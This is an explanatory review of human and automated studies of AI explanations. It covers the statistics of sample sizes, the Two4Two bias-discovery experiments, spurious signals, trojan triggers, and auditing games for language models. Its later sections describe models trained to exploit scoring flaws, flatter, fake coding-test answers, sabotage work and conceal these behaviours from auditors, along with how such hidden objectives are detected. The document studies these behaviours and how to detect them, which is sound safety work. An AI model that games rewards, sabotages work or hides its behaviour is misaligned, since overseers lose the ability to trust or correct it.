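Each participant sees only one kind of explanation in a between-subject design, but several in a within-subject design. Comparing each person's scores with their own other scores removes much of the variation between people. Under the assumptions below, and with a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores, a within-subject study needs about 32 people in total, while a between-subject study needs about 126.

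For bias discovery, however, someone who has found the colour bias with one explanation already knows the answer when they see the next. The researcher could train a second network with a different bias, but would then have to show that both biases are equally hard to find. The between-subject design is usually the better choice, even though it needs more people.

A study can combine the two. Bogani and colleagues gave each person one kind of help but ten birds to classify, so they could compare a person's answers on birds the network got right with that person's answers on birds it got wrong. Ten answers from one person aren't ten independent observations, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this.

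### How many people

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of participants' scores and $\delta$ is the true difference between the group averages. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

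Take a standard deviation of 0.20 and a difference of 10 percentage points. Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.04 \times 7.85}{0.01} \approx 63.$$

A standard deviation of 0.20 is plausible for five yes-or-no questions. It would be 0.18 if people had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, and higher if some people were better than others at all five.

| True difference | Per group, SD 0.20 | Per group, SD 0.25 |
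|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 28 | 44 |
| 10 points | 63 | 98 |
| 5 points | 251 | 392 |
| 3.7 points | 459 | 717 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. The last row uses the gap between counterfactuals and the baseline in the 2022 study, which had 62 and 71 people in those groups. With a standard deviation of 0.20, a study of that size has only about a 19% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points.

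To keep 63 people per group after excluding 20%, the researcher needs 79 per group to finish the study. If they compare two methods with the baseline and use a stricter 2.5% significance level for each test, they need to keep 76 per group.

Researchers have to guess the standard deviation before they collect data. Baer and colleagues assumed 0.173 and calculated that a one-sided test with 50 people per group could detect a difference of 8.6 points. The actual values ranged from 0.125 to 0.237, so some of their comparisons were less sensitive than planned.

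Many studies of explanations skip this calculation. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) notes that most of the 220 user studies Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* gave no reason for their sample size. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. With two groups of eight, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more, assuming the same standard deviation of 0.20.

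### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result means that chance could explain the observed difference, not that the two methods are equally good. Sixt and colleagues write that counterfactuals "performed similarly" to the baseline. But with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +10 points, so counterfactuals could be slightly worse than the baseline or considerably better.

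In a non-inferiority test, the researcher picks a margin in advance and concludes that one method is "not meaningfully worse" than another only if the data rule out a loss larger than that margin. In the example, a one-sided test at the 5% level would rule out a loss of more than about 2 points. Counterfactuals would pass with a margin of 5 points, even though the ordinary test can't show that they are better. To show equivalence, the researcher would also have to rule out a gain of more than 5 points, which isn't possible with these numbers.

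The margin needs a practical justification, because almost any method passes if the margin is wide enough. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. They ran this test alongside the ordinary one. If neither test gives a clear result, the comparison is inconclusive and the study needs more people.

### Floors, ceilings and the pilot study

More participants won't help if the task is far too easy or too hard. If almost everyone finds the bias with the grid alone, no explanation can do much better, which is a ceiling effect. If people can't find it with any of the explanations, all the groups score equally badly, which is a floor effect. A pilot with the baseline can reveal a ceiling effect. The researcher should also test a few people with an explanation that makes the bias obvious, to rule out a floor effect.

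Schuessler and colleagues ran such a pilot in 2021, after ten earlier ones that had shaped the design. They showed 30 people a larger grid of 150 animals and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how plausible it was that the network used various patterns. Most participants (83%) recognised that the network used the legs, which left little room for improvement. Fewer than half found the colour bias or the rotation bias, so a better explanation could help much more with those. Most participants also correctly rejected two irrelevant patterns (90% for one and 83% for the other), so they weren't simply agreeing with everything.

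Thirteen of the 30 people (43%) found the colour bias, but with so few people this is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 61%. It is still precise enough to show that the bias was neither obvious nor impossible to find. For the 2022 study, the researchers cut the grid to 50 animals because they had noticed that people's attention was limited. They then tested the new dataset and grid on another 50 people before the main study, and colour was still hard to find.

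The pilot also shows how an average over all the factors can hide a large benefit. If an explanation raised the share of people who find the colour bias from 43% to 73% and changed nothing else, the average over five questions would rise by only 6 points. Detecting that rise would take about 174 people per group, compared with about 39 for a test of the colour question alone. Sixt and colleagues preregistered only the overall score for comparing explanations. A researcher who expects an explanation to help mainly with one hidden bias should preregister a separate test for it.

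## What participants learned from concepts and counterfactual images

Sixt and colleagues compared the logit-sorted grid with counterfactual images and with concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activity. In their preregistration, they predicted that people would score higher with counterfactuals than with the grid, because counterfactuals show what changes along with the network's score. They also predicted that people would do worse with concepts, because a highlighted region can't separate colour from shape.

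### Making the counterfactual images

An ordinary image classifier discards information as it works, so nobody can recover the exact picture from its final features. The researchers instead trained an invertible network, which also runs backwards. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = \varphi(x)$, called features, and the inverse $\varphi^{-1}(z)$ gives back the same image. A linear classifier computes the logit from the features:

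$$f(x) = w^T z + b,$$

where $w$ contains one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. To change the logit, the researchers add a multiple of $w$ to the features. The new logit is

$$w^T(z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^T w,$$

so they know exactly how far it has moved. If $w^T w$ is 2, for example, and an animal has a logit of −3, then $\alpha = 3$ raises it to +3. Running the network backwards from $z + \alpha w$ produces a picture of an animal with that score.

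This method generates the changed image with the classifier's own inverse, whereas many others use a separate network, which can add changes unrelated to the classifier. Adding a multiple of $w$ is the smallest change to the features that moves the logit by a given amount. But even a small change to the features can alter parts of the image that hardly affect the logit.

The method can't explain an existing, ordinary classifier because it needs a network trained both to classify images and to produce realistic ones when run backwards. The network in this study had 261 million parameters, which is a lot for distinguishing two kinds of block animals.

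*User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, a dissertation by Schüßler, one of the study's two lead researchers, describes an earlier experiment that tested these counterfactuals with photographs of faces. Participants' knowledge of faces influenced their reasoning, and the paper on that experiment did not pass peer review. The team then combined the method with the invented animals.

### Making the concepts

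The concepts came from a method that Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, had developed for ordinary image classifiers. A layer inside such a network describes each patch of a picture by a list of numbers. The method stacks the lists from many pictures into a table $V$ and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables:

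$$V \approx SP.$$

Each row of $P$ is a pattern of activity that serves as a concept, and $S$ records how strongly each patch shows each concept. For each concept, the viewer sees the highest-scoring pictures with their high-scoring regions highlighted.

Sixt and colleagues changed this method in two ways. First, they allowed negative numbers in $S$ and $P$ because the invertible network's activity includes negative values. Zhang and colleagues had excluded negative numbers and found that this made concepts easier for people to interpret. Second, Sixt and colleagues used a layer about halfway through the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues consider the last layer most suitable. The middle layer divides the picture into 8 × 8 patches, which is enough to show roughly where a concept appears.

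The researchers extracted ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the logit. Even these correlations were weak, from 0.21 to 0.34. Squaring them gives the share of the logit's variation that each concept accounted for, from about 4% for the weakest to about 12% for the strongest.

Each concept appeared as two rows of five pictures, one row for each direction of its effect. The rows had no class labels, because a row labelled "more Peeky" would have contained some Stretchies.

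### The grid on its own

The first study was meant to check that at least one bias was hard to find using the grid. All 50 participants saw the grid, and the researchers analysed the answers of 43. Of these 43, 86% correctly said that the legs were relevant, 74% said that block shape was, and 49% said that colour was. In the preregistered tests, colour was significantly harder to find than the legs (P < 0.0001), but shape was not (P = 0.30).

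The network relies more on colour than on shape, but colour was harder to see in the grid, as the researchers had expected.

### Comparing the three explanations

In the second study, 240 people each saw one of the three explanations, and the analysis covers 192 of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the first study for comparison. "Posture" is the question about rotation and bending.

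| Factor | Answer key | Grid, first study | Grid, second study | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 86.0% | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 48.8% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 74.4% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 86.0% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
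| All five | | 73.4% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts, but the five factors average 32.2%.

In the preregistered tests of the overall score, participants did significantly worse with concepts than with the grid (P < 0.001), as predicted. The predicted advantage of counterfactuals was not significant (P = 0.44).

Large differences between factors nearly cancel out in the overall score. Compared with the grid, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 14 points for the legs and 23 for colour, and lowered it by 17 for the background. The researchers tested single factors only for counterfactuals against the grid. They had not preregistered those tests, but they corrected for running eight tests in all. The result for the legs is still clear (P < 0.001), but those for colour and background are borderline (both P = 0.033) and need confirmation in a new study.

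The gain on legs and colour more likely came from what people saw in the counterfactual images than from a greater readiness to answer "relevant". People with counterfactuals did give that answer more often, 65% of the time compared with 54% for people with the grid. But if they had simply been readier to say "relevant", they should also have made more mistakes about posture, and they didn't.

The two grid groups saw the same kind of display, yet the second group scored 7.4 points higher overall, twice the gap between counterfactuals and the grid. For shape the difference was 19 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. Random assignment protects the comparisons within the second study, but a researcher who tests a new explanation should run the grid again with the same pool of recruits instead of using 80.8% as the baseline.

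### Small changes in the background

With counterfactuals, 13 of 62 people wrongly called the background relevant, compared with 3 of 71 with the grid. The counterfactual group's written answers suggest why. Twenty-one people noticed a change in the background, and 12 of them took it as evidence that the background mattered, which accounts for nearly all the mistakes. The other nine thought the change was too slight to matter. Another 29 people saw no change and concluded that the background was irrelevant.

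The researchers checked whether the background had really changed by training a second network on unbiased pictures to estimate the value of each factor. They applied it to rows of counterfactuals that covered almost the whole range of logits. On scales from about 0 to 1, the average change within a row was 0.66 for the legs, 0.62 for shape, 0.44 for colour and 0.045 for the background. The second network's typical error for the background was about 0.01, so the change was small but real. Schüßler suggests that people noticed it because the background takes up so much of the picture.

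Schüßler still considers the counterfactuals faithful to the network, because every feature has at least a marginal influence on it. The single-factor tests partly support this, since background colour had a very weak effect on the logit. The 12 people were therefore right about the pictures, and arguably right that the network used the background a little. But they mistook a tiny influence for a relevant one, and they could not tell from the pictures how much it mattered.

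The size of a change can also mislead people about which factor matters more. Shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals, although the network relies more on colour. The yes-or-no questions could not reveal this problem, but asking participants to rank the factors probably would have.

Sixt and colleagues call for counterfactuals that alter only relevant factors. Simply filtering out small changes would have kept the background from changing, but it could also hide a real, faint bias. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) instead proposes images in which only irrelevant features change. For example, people would have seen directly that the background hardly matters if a row of images had shown it turning from red to blue while the score stayed almost the same.

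### Expecting a rule without exceptions

Many participants assumed that a relevant factor must hold in every image. One person with the grid rejected colour because both animals came in both colours: "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others thought in probabilities. One participant with counterfactuals wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour" and added that this was not always true.

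The grid makes it easy to dismiss colour as irrelevant. Its outer columns mostly contain animals with clear legs, in a nearly even mix of colours, so anyone who looks for exceptions finds them at once. In the counterfactuals, colour shifts consistently with the score, so there are few exceptions. This difference may explain much of the rise from 59% to 82%, though the researchers didn't test it. If so, people can find a bias with counterfactuals without understanding that it is probabilistic.

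The grid also confused 14 participants, who did not understand why the network was "unsure" about an animal whose legs were easy to read. This may be why 10 of the 71 people shown the grid called the legs irrelevant despite the tutorial.

### Why concepts did worse than guessing

The concept group got only 95 of 295 answers right (32%), while guessing would have scored 50% on average. Always giving the same answer can't explain this, because calling every factor relevant would have scored 60% and calling every factor irrelevant 40%. The group used both answers about equally often, but they said "relevant" 37% of the time for factors that were relevant and 75% of the time for factors that weren't.

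More than half of the participants called the legs irrelevant. If they had learned nothing from the concepts, their scores should have been close to 50%, or higher for the legs because of the tutorial. The concepts therefore seem to have led some of them to reject something they already knew. An auditor who drew the same conclusions would have dismissed the colour bias and investigated the background.

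The written answers partly explain the mistakes. Thirty-eight people expected the explanation to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant rejected the legs because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", when highlighting only the legs and the ends of the spine would have made sense. Another saw that in some rows the highlighting covered the animal but not the background, and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". That conclusion was reasonable, and the highlighting could not show which of these mattered.

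These comments don't explain why 81% called the background relevant. With only 8 × 8 patches, the highlighting may have spilled over the animals' edges. A scoring error is also worth ruling out. If someone had coded this group's answers the wrong way round, the true score would be 67.8%, and concepts would still have come last. The researchers report nothing to suggest that this happened.

### Was it the method, the display or the instructions?

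The biggest problem was probably that each concept was only weakly related to the logit, which a better layout couldn't fix. The researchers' changes to the original method may have contributed, since they used an earlier layer and allowed negative numbers.

However, the original method had not passed a test of this kind either. Zhang and colleagues showed people a picture with one concept highlighted, asked which of five candidates it matched, and had them name each candidate in a word or two. This task can show that a concept looks coherent, but people can do well at it without learning anything about how the network decides. Automatic checks may also be unreliable. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) attributes reported improvements in the faithfulness of such explanations to flaws in how researchers measured it. Several earlier measures failed the basic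 check that random concepts should score worse than real ones.

Zhang and colleagues show how much each concept contributes to the network's score, but the display here left out this useful information. Participants saw only pictures and highlighted regions, so they had to work out what the pictures in a row had in common and then whether it affected the score.

The instructions are a less likely cause, because everyone in the analysis had passed the comprehension tests, and the counterfactual group also learned from idealised examples but did far better.

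The generator could help separate these causes. Researchers could make a colour concept by hand and show it in the same layout, with a row of red animals above a row of blue ones and everything else varied equally in both. If people recognised that colour mattered, the problem would lie in the discovered concepts; otherwise, it would lie in the layout or the tutorial.

### Replications and related studies

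Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, or a later study with participants that uses Two4Two. Schüßler describes an experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) as a partial replication of the result for concepts. In that experiment, 125 participants tried to identify which of four types of scene, such as a bedroom, a network had predicted for a photograph. Some saw ten example images of each type. Others saw formulas that added and subtracted points for objects such as a bed or a sofa, and they marked which of these objects were in the photograph.

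Accuracy was 64.8% with formulas of 8 concepts, 63.2% with 16, 63.6% with 32, and 60.0% with the example images. If the four groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between 8 concepts and examples runs from about −9 to +18 points. People with the formulas also took longer and often overlooked objects. They recognised 72% of the objects present when they had 8 to check and 57% when they had 32.

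This result matches the Two4Two study's finding that concepts have no clear advantage over examples. It doesn't replicate the finding that concepts mislead people, since participants shown concepts scored slightly higher here and far above the 25% expected from guessing. People had also labelled these concepts in advance, so participants never had to work out what a concept meant, which was a large part of the difficulty with Peeky and Stretchy.

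Schüßler recommends that practitioners use example-based explanations whenever possible, because they are easy to build, work with any model and do about as well as more complicated methods. Sixt (2024), the dissertation of the study's other lead researcher, describes the result a little differently, as "only a partial improvement" over the baseline. Example-based explanations are a sensible first step, but 41% of people who used the grid missed the colour bias, compared with 18% of those who used counterfactuals, so someone looking for a hidden bias has good reason to try both.

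The nearest recent comparison for counterfactuals uses house prices instead of images. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate prices with help from an AI model. One group saw no explanation, and another saw importance scores for each house's features. A third saw a single changed version of the house that would alter the prediction, and a fourth saw ranges of such changes.

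When participants could see the model's prediction, only the group with ranges estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues write of the "superiority" of ranges. In a second task, participants predicted the model's predictions for new houses without seeing explanations. None of the explanations had made them significantly better at this.

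## Finding a planted signal that nobody has described

Sixt and colleagues drew participants' attention to colour by asking whether it was relevant. An auditor of a real network would have to think of colour unprompted, out of everything that might differ between the classes, such as shadows, image borders and camera settings. The share of participants who found the colour bias is therefore probably higher than it would have been without the question.

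The list of factors can also make a good explanation look less useful than it is. Everyone gets the same hint from the list, including people shown only the baseline, so an explanation that draws attention to something unexpected has less of an advantage. To avoid both problems, researchers have to plant a signal and not mention it.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. They built networks with this kind of defect for three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, and used the spurious score to confirm which networks depended on the added signal.

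They tested heatmaps from four attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation, concept activation and training-point ranking. In concept activation, a method from Kim and colleagues, the user picks a concept and measures how much it matters to the network's prediction of a class. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the network's output for a given image.

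Before the study with people, the researchers compared explanations automatically, using three measures:

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious network and an image with the signal. It compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the signal and compares the spurious network's explanation with a normal network's. A high score is bad, because someone who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
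- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because a normal network would look as if it relied on the signal.

The researchers scored how similar two heatmaps look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of scores across the four attribution methods.

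| Signal and task | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Tag, knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Blur, hands | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Blur, knees | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but they were poor at showing the blur.

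The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. The researchers compared normal networks' heatmaps for tagged images with the ideal heatmap for a network that depends on the tag. For dogs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, almost as high as for the spurious networks. With the simplest attribution method, it was slightly higher for the normal networks (0.76) than for the spurious ones (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in such a heatmap would learn almost nothing about whether the network used it.

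Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of ordinary images give no warning of the tag, but the scores are weaker evidence for this. For three of the four attribution methods, the cause-for-concern scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, so the spurious and normal networks' heatmaps looked quite different. The tag may not be the reason, since two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much. The scores are hard to interpret without that comparison.

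Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks. They then tried an algorithm that cuts images into segments and treats these as concepts, so nobody has to name them. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur. Training-point ranking had a similar weakness, because it pointed to tagged training images only if the user started from a tagged image.

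### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw heatmaps, concept activation scores, training-point rankings or only the network's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

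| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject a network that relied on a spurious signal. Among warned participants, only those who saw concept activation scores rejected such a network, and the researchers claim this success only for visible signals.

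However, the explanations may have had some effect without the warning. All three groups with explanations gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With heatmaps and concept activation, the spurious network also scored a point lower than the normal one. People who saw training-point rankings gave both networks a 3, so the rankings seem to have made them more doubtful in general.

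One-point differences are not very reliable here, though. Warned participants who saw only predictions scored the two networks in the wrong order, giving the spurious one a 4 and the normal one a 3.

A deployment rating is also an indirect test of whether people found the signal. Participants may approve a network they know is biased, as happened in the pilots for Peeky and Stretchy, or give a low rating for a reason unrelated to the signal. Counting the participants who mentioned the signal in their written reasons would be a more direct measure.

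Only 51 of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. The study therefore gives limited evidence about what an experienced engineer like the one in the example would notice.

### Traces that only a trained classifier finds

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first object to the three automatic measures, which they tested on artificial heatmaps, some perfect and some pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the noise scored 0.97 and the perfect heatmaps scored 1.00. On the cause-for-concern measure, both scored 0.99 or more, so the measures barely separated a perfect explanation from a useless one in that test. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random pictures, so the problem must depend on the images or on how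 researchers calculate similarity. Either way, the objection is a good reason to report the score of a random explanation next to the others.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict, from a single explanation, whether the network behind it is spurious or clean. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of correct predictions, so 50% means the classifier learned nothing useful.

The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from spurious networks, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

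$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $P_{\text{spurious}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It has the same unit for a heatmap as for a list of training examples, which makes different kinds of explanation comparable. In practice the trained classifiers were too far from ideal for their loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

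Cardozo and colleagues used simple pictures of flat shapes from dSprites and three-dimensional shapes from 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
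|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80% | 83% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Influential training examples | 89% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% | 60% | 72% | 57% |

Every score is above 50%. On 3dshapes, heatmaps revealed the spurious networks at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used.

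This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. Nobody described the signal to the classifier, but it learned from labelled explanations of 70 networks that all relied on the same signal. An auditor typically has one network and no labels. The experiment also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would notice a square. The classifier may have recognised some other side effect of the altered training data. The scores are best read as evidence that heatmaps contain traces of the signal, which is compatible with people failing to find it.

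### Picking a trigger from eight options

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. If ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, heatmaps of those images can't highlight it. One alternative is feature visualisation, which generates pictures from scratch that push the network towards a chosen class. If the network has learned to connect an object with the wrong class, the object may appear in these pictures.

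Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted onto the image, four by a visual style applied to the whole image, and four by an everyday object that occurs naturally in photographs. The pasted pictures and styles changed the output as intended 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

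The researchers tested nine visualisation methods on 1,000 people, with 100 per method and another 100 who saw all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at the visualisations and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought average accuracy up to 50%, and at least two did little or no better than guessing. None of the methods helped people find triggers that were visual styles. People who saw all nine did best overall, but not by a significant margin. People also did better than CLIP, a program that matches images with text, on the same questions.

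No group saw the options without any visualisations, so the 12.5% baseline is theoretical. The methods that failed provide some evidence that people couldn't guess the triggers from the options alone, since otherwise they should have done well with those methods too.

The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods, without participants, on images with a pasted trigger. Most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the trigger.

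The benchmark became a competition in 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best earlier result with crowdworkers was 49%, almost four times chance. One of the four featured entries beat that result.

In a second challenge, entrants could use any method to name four secret triggers, all everyday objects. This was closer to a real audit because nobody gave them a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four triggers, two named three, and one named only one, for a total of 15 correct answers out of 20. This was much better than the crowdworkers' result, and the answers were harder to guess. But the entrants were specialists using their own tools, and visualisations had already revealed triggers of this type, while visual styles remained hard to find.

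Both entries that named all four triggers also compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which makes anything unusual easier to spot. An auditor who receives only the finished network may not have an unaltered copy. The crowdworkers had help too, since the researchers generated the pictures for the class that each trigger produced. A real auditor would not know which of the 1,000 classes to look at.

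### Human teams and a hidden objective

Researchers call the same design an "auditing game" when they use it with language models. One team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and other teams investigate it without knowing what the problem is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found this objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*.

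This result shows that people can discover a planted objective without a list of candidates. But four teams are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. This kind of test is also a poor way to compare tools. If a tool raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 55 teams with the tool and 55 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Each team can take part only once, because afterwards its members know the answer.

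Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addresses this problem by replacing the teams with AI agents, which can restart from the same state as often as needed. A single agent found the objective from Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The most important tools were those for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity.

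The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may be too high for a new game. They also point out that the agents sometimes struggled with things a person wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so a tool may help an agent but not a person, or vice versa.

### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 language models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing references or opposing AI regulation. They planted each in two ways, by training a model on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used weaker or stronger training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour. The document-trained models admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger training, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary.

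An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. The researchers tried 13 set-ups with 16 runs per model, 11,648 in all, which is far more than a human study could manage.

In the basic set-up, the agent can only chat with the model. The other set-ups each add a tool. Three of these tools change how the model generates text:

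- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- With user sampling, it writes the next message as if it were the user.
- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue from there.

Each of the three also had an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent got all the results at once.

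| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool improved on chat by 22.5 percentage points. User sampling, which has the model write users' messages, shows how such a tool can reveal something nobody has described. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. But under user sampling, the model invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated different users. With the assisted version, the agent found the behaviour in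 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

The gains, and therefore the ranking of the tools, depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The gap may arise because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can reproduce them when it continues raw text. On conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent less successful.

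Tools that look inside the network helped less. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. They did help with some behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation. In one group of models, the agent discovered this opposition through chat in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that lists patterns in the model's internal activity, it did so in 8, because the tool showed activity related to AI policy and the agent then asked about it.

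An agent gets ten guesses per run, so it could list ten well-known faults, such as flattery, and sometimes be right without having learned anything. None of the 13 set-ups measures how often this would happen, because all of them include access to the model. Testing an agent without access would give a baseline for guessing, like the 12.5% in the trojan benchmark. Some of the smaller AuditBench models also failed Kane and colleagues' check for the planted behaviour, so the answer key may be wrong for them. The success rates above come from larger models.

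### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' outputs separately and found that useful evidence often didn't lead to a correct answer. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agents never used it. Some tools distracted the agents. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed activity related to the format of such problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

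A similar gap would explain why a classifier could read heatmaps that people couldn't. The gap also means that testing what an explanation contains can't replace testing what its reader concludes.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe how a researcher noticed what an agent's summary had missed. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations and a report on each model. The researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. The automated reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they did not stand out in the overall summary. The researcher found them by reading the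 highest-scoring conversations.

Only one expert judged the five models, and coin flips would get all five right once in 32 attempts. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide what they were doing. The experiment still gives a reason not to judge an audit only by its summary.

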